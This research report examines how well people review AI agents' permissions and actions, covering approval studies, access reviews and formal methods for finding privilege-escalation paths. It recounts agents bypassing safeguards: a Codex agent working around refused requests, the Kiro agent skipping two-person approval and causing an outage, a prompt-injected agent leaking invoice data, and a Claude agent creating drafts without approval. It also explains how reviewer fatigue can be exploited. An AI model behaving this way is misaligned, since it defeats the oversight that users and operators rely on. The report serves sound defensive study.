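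These figures overstate people's errors, because a flawed plan did not always fail. The plan for paying off a credit card left out looking up the full card number, but the payment task still ended correctly between 66% and 78% of the time, depending on the group. People who trusted that plan were therefore usually right about the outcome.

The currency task is better evidence. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and also sell 5,000 dollars. The plan described both transactions in full but put them under a single main step. Since the agent carried out only one action for each main step, it bought the euros and stopped. The tutorial had explained this rule, and people with editing rights could split the step in two by clicking a button. Even so, the task ended correctly for only 10% of one group with editing rights and 13% of the other.

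The plan in this task matched the request, so a reviewer could recognize the harm only by combining the plan with a fact about the system, much as the support agent's reviewer has to know that the runner executes whatever is in the repository. Some participants could not edit the plan, so the task always failed for them. Among these participants, 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted the plan beforehand. After the agent had finished and the second transaction was missing from the results, 48% and 44% distrusted the outcome. Participants were much better at recognizing the failure afterward than at predicting it, although about half still did not notice that the transaction was missing.

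Reviewing each action had a clearer benefit in the travel task, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Of the people who reviewed the actions, 22% to 23% got the right itinerary, compared with 3% to 6% of those who did not. Roughly three quarters of the reviewers still let the mismatch through, even though it was visible in the action itself. However, in an alarm-setting task, letting participants edit a correct plan but not the actions that followed lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%.

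In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between visible and hidden faults when 36 people supervised a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code failed an automated check and a comment explained the problem, while in others the code passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code and the requirements, run their own examples and question the agent, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults. For 34 of the 43 faults left unfixed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

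Participants readily identified the visible failures, but comparing these with the silent defects is a little unfair because participants could not move on until the check passed. The result for the silent defects is more useful. All the necessary information was on the screen or a click away, and none of it was in another team's settings. Success rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. A person who approves an agent's access may never get this feedback, because a path that nobody has used yet causes no failure.

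### What developers check before they approve

Many developers often approve at least some kinds of agent action without close review, even though they know what commands and files can do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about code review and action approval. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share among the others was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance.

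The "at least one kind" figure counts a developer who often approves only internet access without close review the same as one who does so for all seven kinds of action in the survey. The share who often did so was highest for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36%, and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%. Quick approval can also be reasonable if the agent works in an isolated environment. The survey asked about habits and did not present anyone with a harmful action, so it cannot show how many dangerous requests these developers approved.

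A careful look at the finished code may not make up for a quick look at the actions. Wu and colleagues point out that an action's effects may never appear in the code. For example, an agent that reads a password while fixing a spelling mistake leaves a diff containing only the corrected word. Developers who inspected diffs tended to be more careful about four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. But only 20% of respondents recorded or audited what their agents did, so most would have little to consult if they later wanted to reconstruct a sequence of actions.

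Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. Heavy users may differ in other ways, so the association does not mean that learning about incidents makes people careless.

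*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered survey questions about permission requests, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. 32% checked which file the request named, and 25% looked at the command or title. These details identify what the agent will touch first, but a reviewer could check them all correctly without learning what will happen after that.

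Almost all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. This preference helps protect files from damage, but it is a poor way to limit indirect reach, because reading a file can give an agent the means to do something else, as when the PocketOS agent got its token from one. The 62% who said they would never let an agent see sensitive data recognised part of this danger, but their rule works only if they know which files contain such data.

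Some interviewees had seen agents go further than the interviewees intended. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. The permission covered every project in the workspace, so the agent had direct access to them. By thinking about what else was in the workspace, the interviewee could have foreseen from the request that the agent would be able to change other projects, but not that it would do so.

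Another interviewee was using OpenAI's coding agent Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask permission, and refused several requests. The agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals, but could not tell whether its new approach respected them. This is one person's recollection, and an agent that looks for a permitted alternative may be doing what its user wants. But the case shows a limit of approving actions one at a time. If an agent can get the billing password in two ways, refusing one leaves the other available, and the agent may not need to ask before using it. The researchers suggest letting people choose whether to refuse a single action, such as opening a password file, or anything that would require the password.

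Approval can also fail before the reviewer sees anything. Michael and Roesner set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", then found a logged request showing that the agent could create one without approval. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported incidents, includes a case involving Kiro, an Amazon coding agent. While fixing a bug, Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to the live system, and took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Someone would have had to notice the inherited access earlier, because a reviewer waiting for Kiro's request would have had nothing to refuse. A collection of reported incidents cannot show how often this happens, because it leaves out the cases in which someone did notice.

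### When earlier steps make a request harmful

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates harm visible in a request from harm that depends on a sequence of actions. In its example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary. To see the problem, a reviewer has to recognize that the file contains raw invoice rows and that sending them would break the user's restriction.

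Eighty unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them harmless and half beyond what the user had allowed. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of the agent's actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant earlier steps to the request and summarized their combined effect in a sentence or two. In the invoice case, the summary was that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would transfer it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the user's rule.

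| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

This comparison comes close to testing whether reviewers fail because they lack facts or because they cannot combine them. Adding facts reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third. Combining the facts for the reviewer reduced unsafe approvals by about eight more points, but this second effect is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point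 increase.

The third screen added the user's instructions and the agent's history together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects or show that people mainly need a log. A reviewer may approve the invoice file simply because the rule "summary totals only" is not on the screen. The analysis was also exploratory, as Hossain and colleagues had not registered it in advance.

Hossain and colleagues divided the unsafe requests into "local" violations, which the request itself revealed, and "cumulative" ones, which depended on a sequence of actions, as with the invoice file. With the full log, people approved ten of 40 local violations (25%) and 29 of 80 cumulative ones (36%). When shown the combined effect, they approved 18% and 28%. Cumulative violations were therefore harder to catch on both screens, by roughly ten percentage points, but much of the failure can't be attributed to sequences,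 because people also approved violations that were visible in a single request.

The new screen gave no advantage in the cases that most resemble indirect reach, where a violation depended on a connection across several steps. In these cases, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may not convey a connection that passes through several files, but the number of cases is too small to be sure. People with the log did better on these cases than on unsafe requests as a whole, so the result does not suggest that the longest connections were too hard for them to follow.

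People took less time with the combined effect than with the log, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better. However, according to Hossain and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that an interface could speed up people's search for errors in the work of computer-operating agents and also increase false confidence.

The participants always received correct statements about the combined effect. Outside the experiment, a monitoring program has to generate those statements. The program Hossain and colleagues built missed about one in ten violations in a separate test.

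This task differs more basically from judging indirect reach because a log can list everything the agent did to make the invoice file dangerous. The danger of the support agent's upload lies in what the runner will do afterwards with a role the agent has never held. A perfect log of the agent's actions would show it reading a complaint about the refunds page and writing two files. The publishing role and the secrets store would not appear, because the agent has not touched them.

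### No test of a full permission set

A limited search of research papers in late 2026 found no experiment that showed reviewers everything an agent was permitted to do and measured whether they could find a path of several steps through those permissions. Such a study may exist, but the related papers found in the search covered other questions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied what influences people's decisions about the data an agent may use. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks themselves and watched Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, do eight more on websites with manipulative designs. The harm was on the page in front of them, so they did not have to trace a path to it.

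Reviewers may approve an action even when they foresee its consequences, and this is the finding most likely to carry over. Yan's participants approved some actions of kinds they had earlier ruled out, and almost a quarter of the unsafe requests were approved even when the screen showed their combined effect beside the user's instructions. To refuse, a reviewer who learns that the support agent can reach the billing password still has to decide that this is unacceptable and hold up a colleague's project. Reviewers at work have more at stake than volunteers in a simulation, which could make them more willing to refuse, or less willing if they are under pressure to deliver.

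Readers should not assume that deployment reviewers would make errors at the same rates. Typical decisions in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took between 16 and 39 seconds, while someone approving a new agent could spend an hour on it and phone the platform engineer. Neither Hossain's volunteers nor Yan's participants were chosen for their knowledge of access control. Both differences could make the experiments' error rates higher than those of a careful deployment review. But the experiments' participants were given the relevant facts, or at least had access to them, and did not have to discover that a system like the runner existed.

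The currency task is the closest match in structure, because its outcome depended on a rule that gave harmless-looking words a different effect. The tutorial had explained this one rule, and most participants still trusted the plan. This is some reason to doubt that reviewers would do well with five linked rules that nobody had explained. But it is weak evidence for a general claim, because the flaw was in the plan's layout and some participants may have considered it a technicality.

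A direct test would give reviewers the support agent's permissions and the settings of the runner, the publishing role and the secrets store. Some versions should contain a path to the billing password, and others should look almost the same but have one link closed. Otherwise, a reviewer who refused every agent would get every case right. The experimenter would also have to ask reviewers to describe the path, because two people could refuse the same request for different reasons. If one refused because the publishing role can read the secrets store and the other because they dislike letting agents edit files, only the first would know which permission to change.

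## Whether reviewers fail from lack of attention or lack of ability

A reviewer who approves a dangerous permission may never have tried to work out what it would let the agent reach. People often make these decisions when they are tired or in a hurry, and approving is usually less trouble for them. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the incentives in periodic access reviews. If a manager revokes access that a colleague needs, somebody soon notices and the manager alone is responsible, whereas keeping access that nobody needs has no visible effect, and everyone who approved it in earlier reviews shares the blame.

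If lack of attention explains most failures, rested reviewers with few decisions to make should catch nearly every dangerous permission. Access reviews are a good place to start looking for evidence, because auditors require companies to document the reviewers' answers.

### How few permissions access reviews remove

Baumer and colleagues compare the 1.2% of permissions that reviewers at one company revoked, out of those they were asked about, with the 22.8% that ten experts estimated, on average, to be excessive in mid-sized and large organisations. The 1.2% comes from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021), which Groll (2025) reprints in a doctoral thesis, *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*. The company had more than 15,000 employees and held a review every quarter. In one review, 855 reviewers had to make 71,464 decisions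 about whether an employee should keep a permission. They approved 67,116 (93.9%), revoked 887 (1.2%) and left 3,461 undecided.

If 22.8% of this company's permissions had been excessive, its reviewers would have removed at most one in 18 of the excessive ones. But the experts were estimating for organisations in general, and six of the ten were consultants, who may see worse cases. A company that reviews its permissions every quarter may also have removed many excessive ones earlier. The gap between the two figures suggests that reviewers miss many excessive permissions, but it can't be used to work out how many.

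Groll and colleagues also looked for individual mistakes. Their program built a model of each reviewer from that person's past answers, then had the models vote on everyone else's decisions, giving more weight to models built from similar cases. They applied it to 36,181 decisions about one large application, using settings strict enough to flag only a few. It flagged 33 approvals, and experts at the two partner companies confirmed that 30 were wrong. The method can find only approvals that other reviewers would probably have refused, so it would miss a dangerous path that nobody at the company had noticed.

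The confirmed mistakes had more than one cause. After two employees left the company, their manager marked their permissions for removal, but a system administrator who did not know they had left approved four other permissions for them. Reading the screen more carefully would not have helped the administrator. In other cases, reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too hastily.

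The average workload of about 84 decisions per reviewer does not look excessive, though some people probably had far more. The difficulty of each decision may matter as much as the number. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people about access reviews and found that the difficulties included scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. A reviewer has to know who the users are, what their jobs involve, what their access rights allow and how the policy came about. For example, someone covering for a colleague on leave may have a good reason for access that looks wrong.

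Jaferian and colleagues then designed a new review screen, AuthzMap, and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. (The abstract of Jaferian's thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, gives the number as 430.) People worked more efficiently with AuthzMap in five of seven tasks, but they were more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. The new screen evidently saved reviewers effort but did little to improve their decisions.

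Forcing reviewers to make an effort can also fail. Baumer and colleagues interviewed an expert who runs access management at an insurer and had required reviewers to write a note about each permission. One reviewer got past the check by typing question marks in every box. *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (Kern, 2026) still describes access reviews as costly and of limited effect.

### Changing the answer that is already selected

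Baumer and colleagues tested a simpler way to make reviewers revoke more permissions, by selecting an answer for them in advance. Their 102 participants, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, each played the manager of a fictional marketing department with three teams. A one-page description explained what each team did. Participants decided whether to keep or revoke 160 permissions, of which 80 were needed and 80 excessive. The page contained enough information to get every answer right, though this took some thought.

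The software preselected "keep" for every permission for one group and "revoke" for another. The third group started with no answer selected. Participants could change any answer. The error counts below are calculated from the average revocations and accuracy that Baumer and colleagues published.

| Answer selected in advance | Permissions revoked, of 160 | Excessive permissions kept, of 80 | Needed permissions revoked, of 80 | Average time |
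|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 20 | 8 | 26 minutes |
| Keep | 66.1 | 21 | 7 | 19 minutes |
| Revoke | 77.2 | 16 | 13 | 21 minutes |

People who started with "revoke" revoked about ten more permissions than those who started with no answer, but they made just as many mistakes, roughly 28 or 29 out of 160 in every group. They kept fewer excessive permissions and took away more needed ones. None of the measures of correctness differed significantly between the groups, although with 34 people in each, the study could have missed a moderate difference. (Baumer and colleagues write that the "revoke" group removed fewer excessive permissions. They infer this from a percentage averaged over individuals, which can move differently from the counts.)

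Revoking more permissions therefore doesn't show better judgment, which would mean telling excessive permissions from needed ones more often. One participant revoked everything, which removed every excessive permission but would have left the department unable to work. A company might still prefer more revocation, since it can restore access that somebody turns out to need, and Baumer and colleagues consider some wrong revocations tolerable. But how many needed permissions are lost for each excessive one removed depends on how common excessive permissions are. If only a fifth of the 160 permissions had been excessive and people had erred at the same rates, starting with "revoke" would have removed about two more excessive permissions and about eight more needed ones.

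The experiment also helps separate passive mistakes from active ones. The "revoke" group kept 16 excessive permissions, each time changing a correct preselected answer to a wrong one. The "keep" group did the same when it revoked seven needed permissions. Baumer and colleagues combined these two sets of decisions to simulate a review in which every preselected answer was right. People still made about 23 mistakes in 160 decisions, while a reviewer who changed nothing would have made none. When the researchers combined the decisions in which every preselected answer was wrong, the total was about 34. The preselected answers thus made a difference of 11 mistakes, but accepting whatever was on the screen cannot explain the other 23.

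Some of those 23 may still have been careless. Participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, and their only reward was a chance to win a €100 gift card for taking part. Time spent was unrelated to accuracy overall, though the six people who finished within six minutes did much worse than the rest. Participants' ratings of their own performance matched their accuracy fairly well, which suggests that some knew their work was poor. Baumer and colleagues suspect that motivation mattered, and expect it to matter more in real reviews, where reviewers make more decisions with less information.

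### Approving 93% of an agent's requests

People approve agents' actions about as readily as the company's reviewers approved permissions. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, which Anthropic blames on "approval fatigue". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97% and announced that an automated check would replace most of the prompts.

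An approval rate alone does not measure error, because it depends on what the agent asks for. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses those ten, along with 60 harmless requests that are unhelpful or badly timed. A careless reviewer refuses 70 harmless requests and approves all ten dangerous ones. Both approve 93% of requests. A reviewer who refused only the ten dangerous requests would approve 99%.

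Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to say no. But people can reject a plan because they want the work done differently, even if they see no danger in it. The contrast with commands suggests that users read plans more closely, but it does not show that they judge the danger in plans any better.

To measure how often reviewers err, the experimenter has to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work with the agent. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

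Fatigue would produce a drop like this, which is large in relative terms. But about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts, and exhaustion from a long session can't explain that. They may never have started reading the prompts, since they were working in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, and nobody had told them to expect danger. People also tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, even if they are not tired. The late figure may also partly reflect differences between people, because those who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner.

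Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the commands, so most of the danger could be recognised without knowing another team's settings. Anthropic had a commercial interest in a result that favoured its check over human approval, but the figures for early and late prompts do not depend on that comparison. They show that reviewers can miss a visible danger even when rested, but provide little evidence about whether attentive reviewers can work out what an agent could reach indirectly.

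Users' settings give more direct evidence about indirect reach. In June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that allowed programs such as Python or Node to run without asking. A Python program can start almost any other program, so this is practically the same as allowing every command, which only 5% of users had done outright. Some of the 43% surely knew this and wanted fewer interruptions. Others may have thought they were allowing one tool. The setting is the same in both cases, and counting settings cannot distinguish inattention from misunderstanding.

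### A model of a tiring reviewer

If prompts wear people out, sending more of them could make a system less safe. Turan models this with an automatic filter that scores the risk of each proposed action and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for a fixed number of requests, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 50% at the fiftieth request and 20% from the sixty-fifth onwards.

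Raising the threshold lets more dangerous actions through without review, but the reviewer stays sharper for the actions that remain. Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64%, the best share, let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best share was 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything.

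An attacker could exploit the same weakness by placing one harmful action after many harmless ones. If the filter sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions produce 44 prompts, and the reviewer in the model then misses the harmful one about 40% of the time. If the filter sends only 26%, the reviewer sees 13 prompts first and catches the harmful action.

These results follow from an assumption, and no person reviewed anything in the simulation. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study of how real reviewers tire. The most important assumption here is that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which Anthropic's testers contradict. If the reviewer in the model were only 17% as reliable at every stage, the best share to send for review would stay the same, but with a capacity of 25 the reviewer would catch about 10% of the dangerous actions instead of 7%. Reducing the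 number of requests would still be right but would hardly solve the problem.

### What fresh reviewers still miss

Several of the experiments on policies, code and approvals asked people to make few decisions and involved no colleague they might disappoint. Fatigue cannot explain why Maxion and Reeder's participants did so much better with one file-permission screen than with the other. It fits the PolicySummarizer study even less well, because participants did better with the summaries, which they saw last, when they were more tired.

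Hossain's volunteers made only 12 decisions, and dangerous requests were not rare, but even with the full log they approved 36% of the requests that earlier steps had made harmful. Dawson's students traced their progress with a pen, so they were visibly trying, but they still failed in 41% of trials.

Lack of attention explains a large part of some failures. In the code review experiment by Braz and colleagues, telling reviewers to focus on security raised the share who noticed the logged password by 43 percentage points. But more than half of those looking for security flaws still missed it, although everything they needed was in the code.

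People who had the relevant facts and few decisions to make still missed between a quarter and a half of what they were supposed to find. Students who started with no answer selected missed a quarter, and reviewers looking for security flaws missed half. The tasks differ too much to average the results, and Baumer's participants, who made 160 decisions, were the least rested of these groups. Even in a short session, people may not try hard. Yan's study cannot settle whether reviewers lack attention or ability, because participants may have wanted some of the actions they approved.

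These errors show that reducing reviewers' fatigue would not be enough to enable them to do the job. Some reviewers could not follow the rules or the path. Others reasoned correctly from incomplete facts, like the administrator who did not know that two employees had left. The head of support may likewise not know that the runner exists, and a lighter workload would not fix that.

Reviewers can also stop paying attention because a task is too hard for them. In the experiment by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, participants apparently gave up on the hardest networks. Some reviewers who approve complicated permissions in a few seconds may already have learned that taking longer does not help, though their manager may conclude that they need more time.

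## How formal reachability analysis works and what it can decide

People who trace paths by eye recheck the same places and stop before they have checked everything. A short algorithm avoids both mistakes and solves the documentation example in eight steps. That algorithm is not enough when an agent can change permissions as well as use them, and the methods for that case give weaker or more conditional answers.

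### Searching the documentation example

The path from the support agent to the billing password has five links. A realistic permission graph would also show that the secrets store holds the web host's key, that this key controls the public website, and that the publishing role writes a build log back to the repository. These additions bring the graph to eight nodes and eight links.

*Breadth-first search* keeps a queue of nodes to examine and a record of every node found. At the start, both contain only the support agent. The search removes the node at the front of the queue, follows each link that leaves it, and adds any node not already in the record to both the queue and the record. It repeats this until the queue is empty.

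| Step | Node examined | New nodes found | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support agent | Repository | Repository |
| 2 | Repository | Runner | Runner |
| 3 | Runner | Publishing role | Publishing role |
| 4 | Publishing role | Secrets store | Secrets store |
| 5 | Secrets store | Web host key, billing password | Web host key, billing password |
| 6 | Web host key | Website | Billing password, website |
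| 7 | Billing password | None | Website |
| 8 | Website | None | Empty |

In step 4 the program skips the link back to the repository because the repository is already in the record. If it stores which node led to each new one, it can print a shortest path to the billing password.

An empty queue proves that the program has found every reachable node in the graph, a proof that a human searcher cannot offer. Suppose the program had missed a reachable node. The path to it would contain a first missed node, and the node just before that one would be in the record. But the program follows every link from every node in the record, so it would have found the first missed node too.

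The program examines each node and each link once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus the number of links, written O(|V| + |E|). Branching therefore slows it very little. If 100,000 paths run through only 2,000 different nodes, the program examines 2,000 nodes. It can also handle a step with several requirements. For example, the billing database requires both the password and a network connection, so the program counts the unmet requirements and marks the database as reachable only when the count reaches zero.

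The company wants to cut off the billing password but keep the website reachable, since the arrangement was set up to publish corrections. A program can find which link to remove by deleting each of the eight links in turn and repeating the same search. Deleting any of the first four links on the path cuts off both the password and the website. Only deleting the link from the secrets store to the billing password cuts off the password and leaves the website reachable. In practice, the company would move the password to a store that the publishing role cannot read. If a second readable store held a copy of the password, deleting one link near the end would not be enough, and the program would have to look for the smallest set of links whose removal closes every path.

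### When using a permission changes the graph

Suppose the company takes this advice and moves the password to a finance store that only the billing team's role can read. Weeks later, a developer lets the publishing role edit the permissions of other roles so the pipeline can set up new websites by itself. The runner can also assume a testing role, which can reach only a test server.

A search of the current permissions correctly finds that the agent cannot reach the password under those permissions. But the agent can have the runner assume the publishing role and use it to give the testing role access to the finance store. The runner can then assume the testing role and read the password. The search did not find this path because the testing role had no access to the finance store until the agent changed the permissions.

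A program can allow for this by treating "may edit the permissions of this role" as a rule that adds links. It searches, adds every link the agent could now create, and repeats until a round adds nothing. The process must end because a fixed number of nodes can have only a finite number of links. For example, eight nodes can have at most 56 links of one kind between them.

This works only if the number of nodes is fixed and no step takes a permission away. If the agent can create new roles or agents, there may always be another link to add. If a step removes or uses up a permission, the program may combine two links that could never exist at the same time.

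### The safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied the general form of this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They defined the "safety" problem as deciding, for a given system, whether a subject can ever acquire a particular right to an object. A subject is anything that acts, such as a user or a program, and an object is anything it acts on.

The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman model is a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists that subject's rights over that object. Langweg's *HRU Harrison Ruzzo Ullman Model* lists the six basic operations that can change the table: entering or deleting a right, creating or deleting a subject, and creating or deleting an object. A system's rules are commands that check whether certain rights are present and, if so, carry out some of these operations. For example, a command could enter "read" in the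 testing role's cell for the finance store if the publishing role has the right to edit the testing role.

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof makes a permission system imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed list of instructions. Rothstein (2005) outlines the proof in a lecture, *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*.

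In the imitation, roughly, each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the square becomes a right that the subject has over itself. Another right links each subject to the next to keep the squares in order. The subject for the square the machine is reading also holds a right that represents the machine's current state. Each instruction becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones, and when the machine runs out of tape, a command creates a new subject. One special right appears only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether a subject will acquire that right could also tell whether any machine will halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

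The result applies to algorithms that must work for every possible set of rules, so the question may still be answerable for a particular company. If commands cannot create subjects or objects, the table can take only a finite number of forms, and a program could in principle try them all. This might take a very long time, because 100 cells that can each hold or lack one right have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, more than 10³⁰.

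Harrison and colleagues also found that safety is decidable for *mono-operational* systems, in which each command carries out only one basic operation. A command can create a subject but cannot link it to its neighbour in the same step, so the system cannot imitate a growing tape. Tripunitara and Li argue in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that the original proof of how hard these systems are to analyse was mistaken, because it assumed that they never need to lose rights. Their corrected proof places the problem in the class NP. If such a system can leak a right, there is a sequence of commands that demonstrates the leak and that a computer can check quickly, although finding it may take far longer.

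### Taking and granting rights

Simple rules can make the question easy even when subjects can create new objects. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, recounts that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the *take-grant* model in the same year, and that a program can decide the safety of a system under this model in time proportional to the system's size.

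In this model, a subject with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds. A subject with the "grant" right over another can pass any right it holds to the other. Subjects can also give up their own rights and create new objects over which they have full rights.

Suppose Ana can read the payroll file and has the take right over Ben, who has no rights over Ana. It looks as if rights can move only from Ben to Ana, but Ben can get access to the payroll file if Ana cooperates:

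1. Ben creates a folder and has the take and grant rights over it.
2. Ana uses her take right over Ben to copy his right to grant things to the folder.
3. Ana grants the folder the right to read the payroll file.
4. Ben takes that right from the folder.

Rights can therefore move in either direction along a take or grant link. When every node is a subject, the test is whether a chain of these links, pointing in any direction, connects Ben to somebody who holds the right. A single breadth-first search can check this. Files and other passive objects cannot take or grant rights themselves, so a chain that runs through them must have its links pointing in certain directions, but checking this still takes only linear time. New objects don't complicate the test because they can only pass rights along, as Ben's folder did.

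The test assumes that everyone on the chain will help. This assumption is cautious for human colleagues but more realistic for agents, since one malicious document can mislead several of them.

Information can spread even where rights do not. If Ana can read the payroll file and write to a shared file that Ben reads, she can copy the figures across, and Ben learns them without a right to the payroll file. Matt Bishop and Lawrence Snyder later extended the model with rules for this kind of indirect reading. The healthcare worker got patient records this way, by asking a colleague's agent. A search for the paths information can take would have found the one through the agent.

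### Turning cloud policies into formulas

Real access rules are more complicated than taking and granting. A single AWS policy can refer to patterns of file names, times of day and network addresses, so it covers far more possible requests than anyone could draw as nodes. A program can instead translate the policy into a logical formula. For AWS, the formula has this form:

```
permitted = allowed AND NOT denied
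```

The musician's policy allows everything and then denies every file except the chosen songs and lyrics. Its formula is "true AND NOT (NOT (song OR lyrics))", which simplifies to "song OR lyrics", without the double negative that makes the policy hard to read.

To check that nobody can fetch the musician's contracts, the program gives the formula "permitted AND contract" to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. The solver looks for values that make the formula true, and it can handle text and numbers as well as yes-or-no facts. Any values it finds describe a request that breaks the requirement. If it proves that there are none, the policy meets the requirement for every possible request. Solving the formula "permitted by the new policy AND NOT permitted by the old one" similarly shows what access, if any, a rewrite has added, a question that most people in the PolicySummarizer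 study got wrong when working from the policy text.

These proofs cover only the policy as it stands. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) notes that two AWS tools, Zelkova and IAM Access Analyzer, verify what the rules currently permit, not what permissions an account may later acquire. Its example is a service account that can only read today but has repeatedly become an owner and then a reader again. An audit on a day when the account can only read rates it as low risk. Parisel proposes rating the account by the most powerful state in the cycle, but his method uses recorded changes, so it cannot reveal a change that nobody has made yet.

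*Model checking* explores the states a system can enter and looks for one that breaks a requirement. It can include changes that have never happened, but the states do not always include changes to permissions. *Model Checking Access Control Policies* (Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu, 2023) translates rules from Google's cloud for a model checker called NuSMV. In one example, Alice may publish messages to a single channel inside a project. The checker correctly rejected the statement that she could publish at the level of the whole project, because permissions in Google's cloud pass down from a project to its contents, not up. But the model has only two states, "grant" and "deny", so it tests a fixed set of rules much as a solver does.

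To cover changes in permissions, the model has to describe how each action alters them. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TAC*, describe such a method by Shevrin and Margalit, which uses bounded model checking. For a bound of ten actions, the program makes eleven copies of every fact, such as "the testing role can read the finance store", one for the starting moment and one for the moment after each action. It then adds formulas that connect each moment to the next. For example, the testing role can read the store at moment five if it could already do so at moment four or if the agent used the publishing role to grant it access in between. A solver then looks for a sequence of actions that gives the agent the password.

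If the analysis finds no working sequence of up to ten actions, none exists in the model, but a longer sequence might still work. Somebody also has to write a formula for every kind of action. Hu and colleagues report that Shevrin and Margalit mostly covered 21 known methods of gaining permissions, while AWS has more than 14,000 operations.

### Finding privilege escalation with TAC

*Privilege escalation* means using existing permissions to gain others that one was not supposed to have. TAC, the program that Hu and colleagues built, searches AWS accounts for it. The researchers went through the documentation of all AWS operations and picked out those that can pass permissions from one identity to another. They grouped these into 219 templates, each of which records the kind of identity the permissions come from, the kind that receives them and the operations that cause the transfer.

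| How an identity gains permissions | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Attach a new policy to itself | 15 |
| Delegation | Update a deployment so that AWS gives another program a more powerful role | 149 |
| Inheritance | Join a group | 6 |
| Code execution | Replace the code of a program that runs with other rights | 42 |
| Credential takeover | Create a new access key for another user | 7 |

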